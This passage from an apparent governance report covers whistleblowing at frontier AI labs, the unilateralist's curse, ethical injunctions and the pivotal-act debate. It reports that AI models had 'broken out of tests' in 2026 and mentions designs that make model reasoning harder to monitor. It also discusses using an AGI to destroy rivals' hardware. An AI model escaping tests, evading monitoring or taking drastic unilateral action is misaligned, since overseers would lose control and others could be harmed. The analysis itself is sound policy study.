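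The federal bill would fill several of these gaps. It covers contractors and applies in every state, and employees could not sign away its protections in an employment contract or an arbitration clause. Neither the bill nor SB 53 covers reports to an independent evaluator such as METR. The *Right to Warn* signatories had asked for such a channel, and it became important in October 2026.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

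On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company's investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

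A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they do not believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond the mandates of their jobs. The table combines the letter with their separate comments on the reasons OpenAI gave.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's answer |
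|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | Alignment tests and cross-company work on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
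| Wang | Managing safety programmes | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI disputes this version. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had violated clear policies. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations but did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI gave him his reason only verbally, so there is no document that would confirm whether METR came up.

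Other explanations appeared later in the month. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, on the messaging app Signal. All three deny that they ever passed confidential material to outsiders. The disappearing messages don't show that they did, since many people use the setting for privacy, but it also deleted any messages that might have cleared them.

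The dismissals are documented, as are the researchers' roles in the investigation. What they shared, with whom, and whether they had permission are in dispute, and OpenAI has published no evidence that would let an outsider decide. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". If this is right, a conscientious employee could have broken a rule without realizing it, and OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear looks doubtful. But the researchers are not neutral judges of how clear the rules were.

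Both sides' supporters have gone further than the evidence allows. The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", though the researchers do not claim to have exposed a hidden danger. They say they were doing their jobs, and they deny leaking the story about Astra's design that *The Information* published in September. Koch stresses that OpenAI dismissed them two days after it signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside evaluators. The timing looks bad but is weak evidence of a motive, because the company had presumably begun investigating before it signed.

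OpenAI also had reason to worry about secrets. The dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position will investigate leaks aggressively, and may be unable to say publicly what somebody leaked without repeating the leak.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 would probably not cover the researchers if OpenAI dismissed them for speaking honestly to METR or Redwood during an incident investigation, since neither organization is a government authority or part of the company. They would have a stronger claim if they could show that concerns they had raised with their managers contributed to their dismissal.

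The dispute also resembles an earlier one. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Silicon UK reported. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI disputed much of his account. Two and a half years later, employees still seem unsure what they may share with outside experts.

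Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to speak. Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI could reduce this fear without conceding anything about the three. The researchers asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and a page of written rules on who may share what information with which evaluators would help a lot. OpenAI and the researchers could also jointly choose an independent lawyer to review the company's evidence and publish only a conclusion. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

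### Leaving in public

An employee who doesn't trust any channel can resign and explain why. Jan Leike did this in May 2024, when he left OpenAI's superalignment team and wrote that the company's safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another OpenAI researcher resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes her New York Times essay, in which she warned of "a potential for manipulating users".

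Resigning publicly is quick and needs no hotline, regulator or new law. It is also credible, since a person who gives up a well-paid job probably means what they say. It is less credible when the person moves to a rival. Leike joined Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) called OpenAI's archrival, so a sceptic could say that he had an interest in criticizing his old employer. But other people familiar with the team backed up his complaint about computing power.

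People who resign can usually describe only their general worries, because they still owe the company confidentiality. Their knowledge also goes out of date within months, and the company loses people who might have noticed the next problem. By August 2024, nearly half the staff who had worked on OpenAI's long-term risks had left within several months, according to Kokotajlo in Fortune (2024). If half of the fifty people who would notice a breach resign beforehand, the chance that somebody reports it falls from 92% to 72% under the detection formula. Those who remain may also be more comfortable with the company's choices, which would make a report even less likely.

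Employees can also speak out together while keeping their jobs. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. A company can dismiss three people much more easily than 394, as OpenAI's board learned when most of the staff threatened to leave in November 2023. But a petition suits widely shared opinions about policy, and is little use to an engineer when only three people know about a gap in monitoring.

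### Evidence from other industries

Insiders catch wrongdoing that official monitors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| The media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
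| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Employees revealed as many cases as the auditors and the SEC together, although detecting such frauds was part of the auditors' and the SEC's job. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. The sample includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so the figures don't show what share of all frauds employees reveal.

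Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, and health care fraud often involves government money. But health care differs from other industries in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that rewards work.

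*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) strengthens the argument. It examined court decisions that made these lawsuits more or less attractive in different parts of the United States. Where the incentives improved, whistleblowers filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and more ended in settlements. If rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

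Rewards may also deter fraud. Since 2010, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those penalties exceed $1 million. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that already faced similar state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

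Some evidence also favours internal channels. Stubben and Welch (2020) found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that companies whose employees used the internal hotline more tended to face fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. A busy hotline is therefore probably a good sign, though good management may explain both the hotline use and the better legal record. AI companies could publish how many safety concerns their staff raise each quarter and how many lead to a change. If the number of concerns fell suddenly after a controversial dismissal, it would be worth asking why.

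Whistleblower rewards suit fraud better than AI risk, because fraud breaks a law, leaves a trail in the accounts and leads to penalties from which a government can pay rewards. A reward of 30% of the penalty under SB 53 would be at most $300,000 per violation, far less than the equity many AI researchers hold. For rewards to work at frontier developers, legislators would have to raise the penalties or pay from a separate fund. Public companies are a partial exception. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public, its employees can seek an SEC reward, and federal protection from retaliation, for reporting that the company misled investors about safety. This covers false statements to investors, but not a danger that the company described honestly or never mentioned.

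### Remedies on a short horizon

Anti-retaliation laws mostly promise compensation later. Suppose an employee expects to lose $2 million in pay and equity if the company retaliates, and sees an even chance of that. Without legal protection, speaking costs her $1 million in expectation. Suppose also that a court would have an even chance of awarding her the full $2 million. The table shows how much the prospect of that award lowers her expected cost, using the same discount rates as before.

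| | Award after three years | Award after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly risk of the end | about $690,000 | about $540,000 |
| 50% yearly risk of the end | about $950,000 | about $660,000 |

For someone who sees a 50% yearly risk, an award three years away offsets only about a twentieth of the loss, while the same award within six months would offset about a third. Under the proposed federal law, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. That wait alone would take up a quarter of a two-year horizon. A judge can order the company to reinstate her in the meantime, which may be worth more to her than the final award.

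However, the calculation treats the employee's loss as immediate, when much of it is future pay and reputation. If she expects decisive AI within two years, a ruined career in 2035 also matters less to her. The people most worried about AI may be the most willing to speak, as Kokotajlo was. A short horizon therefore weakens whistleblowing's legal protection but may strengthen the motive to use it, which is unusual among commitment devices. The same motive can lead someone to leak material that should have stayed secret.

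### Secrecy and the need to warn

Some of an AI company's secrets protect everyone. An employee who tried to prove the company was careless by publishing a model's weights or a working method for building a weapon could do more harm than the carelessness itself. *Right to Warn* accepts that staff should protect trade secrets as long as other channels for raising concerns are working.

But most warnings don't require such details. The engineer can say that a training run had no monitoring without explaining how the model works. In general, an employee can report that the company broke a particular promise and say where an investigator could find the records. A company that punishes someone for disclosing only this is protecting its reputation rather than its technology.

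Warnings are harder to handle when they make no sense without the secret. Korbak and colleagues worry about designs that make a model's reasoning more difficult to monitor, and nobody can fully explain that danger without describing the design. Such a warning needs a recipient with the expertise to understand it and the security to protect it. Journalists have neither, and a state attorney general would have to hire people to provide both. The evaluators inside Anthropic come closer to meeting these requirements, but they can't order the company to do anything.

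American intelligence agencies have an official procedure for the same problem. An employee with an urgent concern about classified work can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The procedure doesn't require making the secret public, and it is fast enough to be useful even to somebody who expects decisive AI within a year.

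Officials can still obstruct this channel. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found it credible and urgent within the 14 days allowed. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it by the deadline. The committees received it 44 days after the filing, and only after the inspector general had told them it existed. A similar channel for AI companies should therefore let the official who judges a complaint send it directly to whoever can act on it, bypassing anyone it might embarrass.

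## Norms against secret unilateral action

An employee who finds every reporting channel blocked may decide to act alone, for instance by leaking a model's design or sabotaging a training run. A company convinced that a rival is about to cause a catastrophe might consider sabotaging the rival. Both would be unilateral actions, meaning consequential steps that one person or group takes without the agreement of others they affect. Penalties do little to deter people who break rules out of conviction, so restraint depends largely on norms that people accept before they face the choice.

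### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this problem with the story of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

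Suppose several AI researchers have independently found a cheap way to make models more capable, and each is deciding whether to publish it. All of them want what is best for the world. On some scale the true value of publishing is −1, so it would do harm. Each researcher's estimate is the true value plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher publishes if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1. The chance of that, p, is 16%. By the formula used for whistleblowers, the chance that at least one of N researchers publishes is

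**P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**.

That gives 58% with five researchers and 82% with ten, although nobody is selfish or unusually bad at estimating.

| True value of publishing | One researcher | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |

The bottom row may be too reassuring. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that people have little data on rare disasters, so their estimates depend on models and differ widely. If the errors were twice as large, the bottom row would match the middle one.

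### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They can share their evidence, discount their own estimates, or follow a group decision they still disagree with. The table applies several procedures to five researchers, both when publishing is worth −1 and when it is worth +1.

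| How the five decide | Harmful publication goes ahead | Helpful publication goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone can veto | Under 1% | 42% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse, where the most pessimistic person decides for everybody. A norm requiring everyone to agree before anyone acts would therefore block most of the good steps along with the bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution.

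Researchers who can't communicate can still require a higher estimated value before they act. If the true values of possible actions also follow a standard normal distribution, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four people should each act only when their estimate exceeds about 1. That cuts the chance of the harmful publication from 50% to 9%, while the helpful one still goes ahead 94% of the time. Few people could do this calculation in a real crisis, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to existing laws, or acting only if a majority of those able to act would probably approve.

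Scientists have jointly paused research before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

### Shared errors and timid groups

The figures so far assume independent errors, which is unrealistic for colleagues who read the same forecasts and talk to each other. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful result falls from 58% to 41% with five researchers, and from 82% to 54% with ten. If their errors are identical, the chance is 16% for a group of any size.

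Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make averaging estimates less effective. When five people with independent errors average their estimates, the risk falls to about 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 10%. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore look for a person likely to be wrong for different reasons, usually someone outside their own company.

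A group can also be too cautious. Suppose everybody's estimate is one unit too low on average. If the five act separately, the harmful publication happens 11% of the time and the helpful one 97% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the chance of the helpful publication to 50%. In a timid group, the curse offsets some of the timidity, and a norm of conformity makes matters worse. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas recognized this possibility in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), but thought it might be rare.

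An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that conformity is already common because of loyalty, fear of punishment and the hope of promotion. It lists dissenters who were later vindicated, including Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle of conformity might not have improved history overall. But they suspect that people remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that modern scientists, who are rewarded for originality, are much less timid than their predecessors.

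Armstrong argues that the unilateralist's curse matters most where no later check exists, which helps to settle where the norm is worth having. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials can catch the problem. Such checks are missing for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 Armstrong thought future AI would involve all three. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires developers to get permission before training a model.

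A reader of the online essay suggested a useful compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A group gains more from consultation if its members form their own opinions first.

### Rules that hold against one's own reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, favours something firmer than consultation. His *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) defends rules against doing certain things even when they seem right. He gives two main reasons. First, human brains are "corrupted hardware", so a person who concludes that they should rob banks for the greater good is more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a real exception. Second, some kinds of action, such as self-deception, occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person never considered.

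Yudkowsky argues that people can't rely on a second calculation that allows for both problems, because the same unreliable brain would do that calculation too.

To illustrate the first reason with invented numbers, suppose that secret fraud is the best choice on one occasion in 1,000. A clever person recognizes 90% of these occasions, but also wrongly concludes that fraud is best on 1% of the others. When this person concludes that fraud is justified, the chance that they are right is only about 8% (0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00999)).

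However, this argument doesn't support a rule without exceptions. If the rate of false alarms were 0.01% instead of 1%, the same person would be right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky himself doubts whether he can endorse absolute injunctions. He describes Norwegian saboteurs who sank a civilian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War. They killed 18 people and didn't warn a watchman who had helped them. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have got the bomb even if the heavy water had arrived, but he can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs.

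Few people know their own rate of false alarms, and pressure probably raises it. Yudkowsky observes that people who think they have outgrown an ethical rule nearly always want a looser one. If they were simply correcting errors, we would expect more of them to want a stricter one. He advises people to decide whether to trust themselves before they are tempted.

People with unreliable judgment can also make excuses for doing nothing. An employee with an absolute rule against disclosing confidential information would keep quiet about a concealed danger. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for forbidding acts with a terrible record, such as fraud, violence and lying to supporters, and gives much less reason to forbid dissent.

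### Integrity for people who count consequences

Christiano (2016) proposes a different discipline in *Integrity for consequentialists*. He chooses actions by their consequences, but pretends that choosing an action causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who would choose it.

Suppose a developer is considering skipping a promised safety test to beat a rival. Under Christiano's rule, it must weigh the benefit of skipping the test against how regulators and recruits would have treated it if they had always known it would do so in these circumstances. The regulators might have demanded a stricter law, and some recruits would have gone elsewhere. The harm to the developer from these reactions will usually exceed what it gains by skipping the test.

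The pretence has some basis in fact, because people judge one another from past dealings, reputation, knowledge of similar people and attempts to read character, all of which are at least loosely connected to what a person would really do. Christiano adds that secrecy helps less than it seems to. If Alice has a 5% chance of catching Bob misbehaving instead of a 50% chance, she has reason to draw a conclusion about ten times as strong when she does catch him, so the penalty in the formula grows as the chance of detection falls.

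Christiano's rule also deals with endgame reasoning better than ordinary concern for reputation does. A company that expects the world to change within a year has little future trust to lose, but under the rule, the benefits it has already gained from years of trust also count. Christiano thinks people should act on the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, so he rejects the objection that breaking the promise now can't remove those benefits. Readers who don't share this view of rational choice will find his argument weaker when little time seems to be left.

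LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction* gives the example of a murderer who confesses to a priest only because he expects the priest to keep silent. If priests were known to make exceptions for murder, murderers wouldn't confess, and no priest would have the chance to make one. Similarly, companies would show much less to embedded evaluators who were known to leak whenever they felt sure it was justified.

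Other people may find calculated integrity less reassuring than Christiano hopes. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an essay written partly in response, observes that people put more trust in someone who abhors lying than in someone who avoids it to protect their reputation. Christiano's rule also permits some lies, for instance when refusing to answer a question would reveal a secret. A regulator might reasonably prefer a company that simply doesn't lie. Six years after writing the post, Christiano still broadly endorsed it, but he was less confident about everything in the area. He had also become more sympathetic to moral norms that don't rest on consequences.

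### The dispute over pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single drastic step meant to move humanity off a dangerous path. The usual example is a developer that builds the first safe AGI and uses it to destroy its rivals' computer hardware. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out the argument he had heard for it from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
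2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to shut down the other projects by force.

Critch, an AI researcher, accepts the first two steps, except that he would say "the world" lets the projects continue. He rejects the third because the group doesn't have to act alone. Well before it has AGI, it will probably have alarming new capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

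Critch also argues that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Other institutions won't trust a company that plans to attack its rivals, and the rivals will race harder, partly out of fear for their own safety. The company will also have to hire people who are willing to violate other people's boundaries. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that the chief executive would have to wonder whether those employees might one day sneak out with a copy of the AGI.

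The best objection to these norms is that waiting for agreement may mean disaster. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. In the debate that followed Critch's first essay, Yudkowsky challenged him to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Yudkowsky thought this ban should be far easier to achieve. Another reader imagined a developer with a safe AGI and a rival one day behind with an unsafe one, which would leave too little time to persuade a government to act.

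Acting alone is safer for a developer only if it carries a lower chance of catastrophe than waiting for others. Yudkowsky believes the chance of catastrophe from waiting is very high, so even a dangerous act could be worth the risk. Critch thinks that chance is lower, and that planning to act alone raises it for everyone by speeding up the race.

The curse also applies to estimates of w. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that waiting is fatal, there is a 41% chance that at least one does so and attacks the others. The attack could itself cause the catastrophe if the attacker is also wrong that its own AGI is safe.

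Events since 2022 have given Critch some support. One reader who had doubted that demonstrations would move governments admitted about a year later that the world had come slightly closer to stopping AI research. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down the AI race* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after models had broken out of tests, employees of AI companies petitioned the American government to help slow the industry. But the accords and lawsuits that followed still give no one a dependable way to stop a reckless developer, so w could be uncomfortably high.

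Critch wants several states and companies to build an emergency shutdown capability together, so that no AI company holds it alone. Yudkowsky replied that such proposals sound less frightening only because they are vague. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. Yudkowsky is right that a joint plan could also be dangerous, but more people would have a chance to find its mistakes before anyone used it.

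### How a norm binds without a court

In a small field, word of a betrayal reaches most of the people whose cooperation the betrayer will need. Shared expectations also help. A microbiologist who expected everyone else to respect the 1974 moratorium had less reason to fear losing a race by respecting it.

A group can also expel people. Stop AI, a protest group that wants to end AGI development, openly favours civil disobedience, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), and the group's website praises what "non-violent movements" can achieve. In November 2025 the group announced that it had expelled one of its founders. It alleged that he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and said it had told the police that it feared for the safety of AI developers. These allegations are the group's own, but they show activists who think very little time is left choosing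 to warn the people they oppose.

Habits matter because a person under pressure has little time to work out a moral position. Critch had often heard people at community events say that an AI company should "melt all the chip fabs", then explain that they were exaggerating. He wanted to discourage such jokes, partly because outsiders might take them seriously. The jokes could also make a drastic plan feel normal to somebody who later has the means to carry it out.

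One reader of Critch's essay objected that norms restrain only good people, so if careful developers renounce force, a ruthless one can still use it. This is true, and it is a reason to have laws and physical safeguards too. But norms can still help with the unilateralist's curse, because it is a problem among good people, whom norms can restrain.

### What FTX shows about community norms

Norms enforced by the threat of exclusion also fail when the person they should deter funds the community. Sam Bankman-Fried, for example, was among effective altruism's largest donors until FTX collapsed.

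In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, and that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand.

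Bankman-Fried's motives are much less clear. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and was cooperating with prosecutors, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit that view. Judge Kaplan emphasized his wish for political influence. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front. The jury had to decide whether he meant to defraud people, not why, so its verdict doesn't show that he stole because he expected powerful AI soon.

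Whatever his motives, the fraud fits the arguments for firm rules. It depended on secrecy, since customers wouldn't have deposited their money if they had known what he would do with it. It also damaged causes he claimed to support, because charities lost promised grants and had to explain their connection to him.

MacAskill's statement was one of several quick public responses, and the staff of FTX's main grant-making fund resigned within days. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organizations, later agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. The charity also hired the law firm Mintz, which reported finding no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud.

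The movement had said before the collapse that people shouldn't do serious harm for the greater good, so the norm existed, but enforcing it was harder. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that former colleagues had warned some of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier, after a 2018 dispute that led many of Alameda's staff to leave. Those warnings concerned dishonesty and bad management rather than the later theft, which professional investors also missed. It would be unfair to blame charities for failing to uncover a fraud he was hiding, but they could have looked harder at complaints about his honesty before making him a public example of the movement's ideals.

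A community that depends on a few donors could send such complaints to someone whose salary doesn't come from those donors. It could also limit how much of any organization's budget comes from one person, so that the organization can still refuse the money.

### Warning, refusing and working in secret

The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to disclose it. Disclosure is welcome if the secret is a skipped safety test but alarming if it is a method for making a weapon. People who want to warn the public can usually leave out dangerous details.

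Anyone considering secret unilateral action should also think about whose agreement counts. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and his coauthors accept that most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, but they answer that the imagined vote could include outsiders, such as the citizens affected by the war. An AI researcher could likewise ask what the public would want if it understood the risk, instead of polling colleagues who all own shares in the company.

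Refusing to do a piece of work needs much less justification, because the company can assign someone else and the employee can change their mind. Secretly doing the work badly is very different, because other people then rely on a safeguard or result that doesn't exist. A refusal has more serious consequences when one person holds a veto, such as a key needed to shut a system down.

Secret research is the hardest to judge. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Developers who speed up because of what they imagine a rival is doing could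 also be overestimating the threat. They may have to keep their methods secret, but they can still tell a government institute that a project exists and what safeguards it has.

Protesters have mostly chosen open methods, even when they believe very little time is left. *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* discusses a protest in September 2025 and quotes the appeal "Let us act as if this emergency is real." One defence of choosing Anthropic was that many of its employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance might start an argument inside the company. Futurism reports that this strike lasted 30 days, and that in 2026 the group Stop the AI Race marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. On 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of another hunger strike outside Anthropic. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human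 barricades*, sees a gap between the movement's urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures. The gap may exist because some protesters don't fully believe their own forecasts, but a working norm against drastic action would also produce it.

### Four tests before acting alone

These arguments support four practical tests for anyone considering acting alone. The first, from Christiano, is whether the plan would still work if everybody knew about it. The second is whether the action can be reversed, since Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the mistake. The third is whether the actor has consulted someone who makes different errors. The fourth is whether the people affected could endorse a rule that let everyone in the same position do the same thing.

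| Action | Open | Reversible | Outsiders consulted | Others could endorse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using customers' money for good causes | No | Repayment took years | No | No |
| Destroying rivals' hardware | Not beforehand | No | No | Rivals could use it too |
| Chaining a company's doors | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Disputed |
| Hunger strike | Yes | Until health fails | Not necessarily | Mostly, since the striker bears the risk |
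| Reporting a broken promise to a regulator | To the regulator | Not once others know | Yes | Yes |

The third row describes a Stop AI protest in February 2025. Members locked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, and announced through a bullhorn what they were doing, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group’s criminal trial*. Police removed some of them. The protest broke the law and imposed the group's judgment on other people, but the group acted openly, and the company could undo the effects within hours.

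The tests can conflict. An employer who is told about a leak in advance would often prevent it, and OpenAI's directors had an understandable reason in 2023 to hide their plan to dismiss Altman. Someone who can't be open with everyone should consult more carefully and choose the step that is easiest to undo.

Even one honest consultation makes harmful publication much less likely. If each of the five researchers promises to publish only when an outsider, with independent errors of the same size, also thinks publishing would do good, the chance that the harmful result comes out falls from 58% to 12%. A helpful result of equal size still comes out more than 99% of the time. The consultation takes an hour by phone, which even someone who thinks only a year is left has time for. Researchers could choose the person now, while they are calm, and pick someone who doesn't share their forecast.
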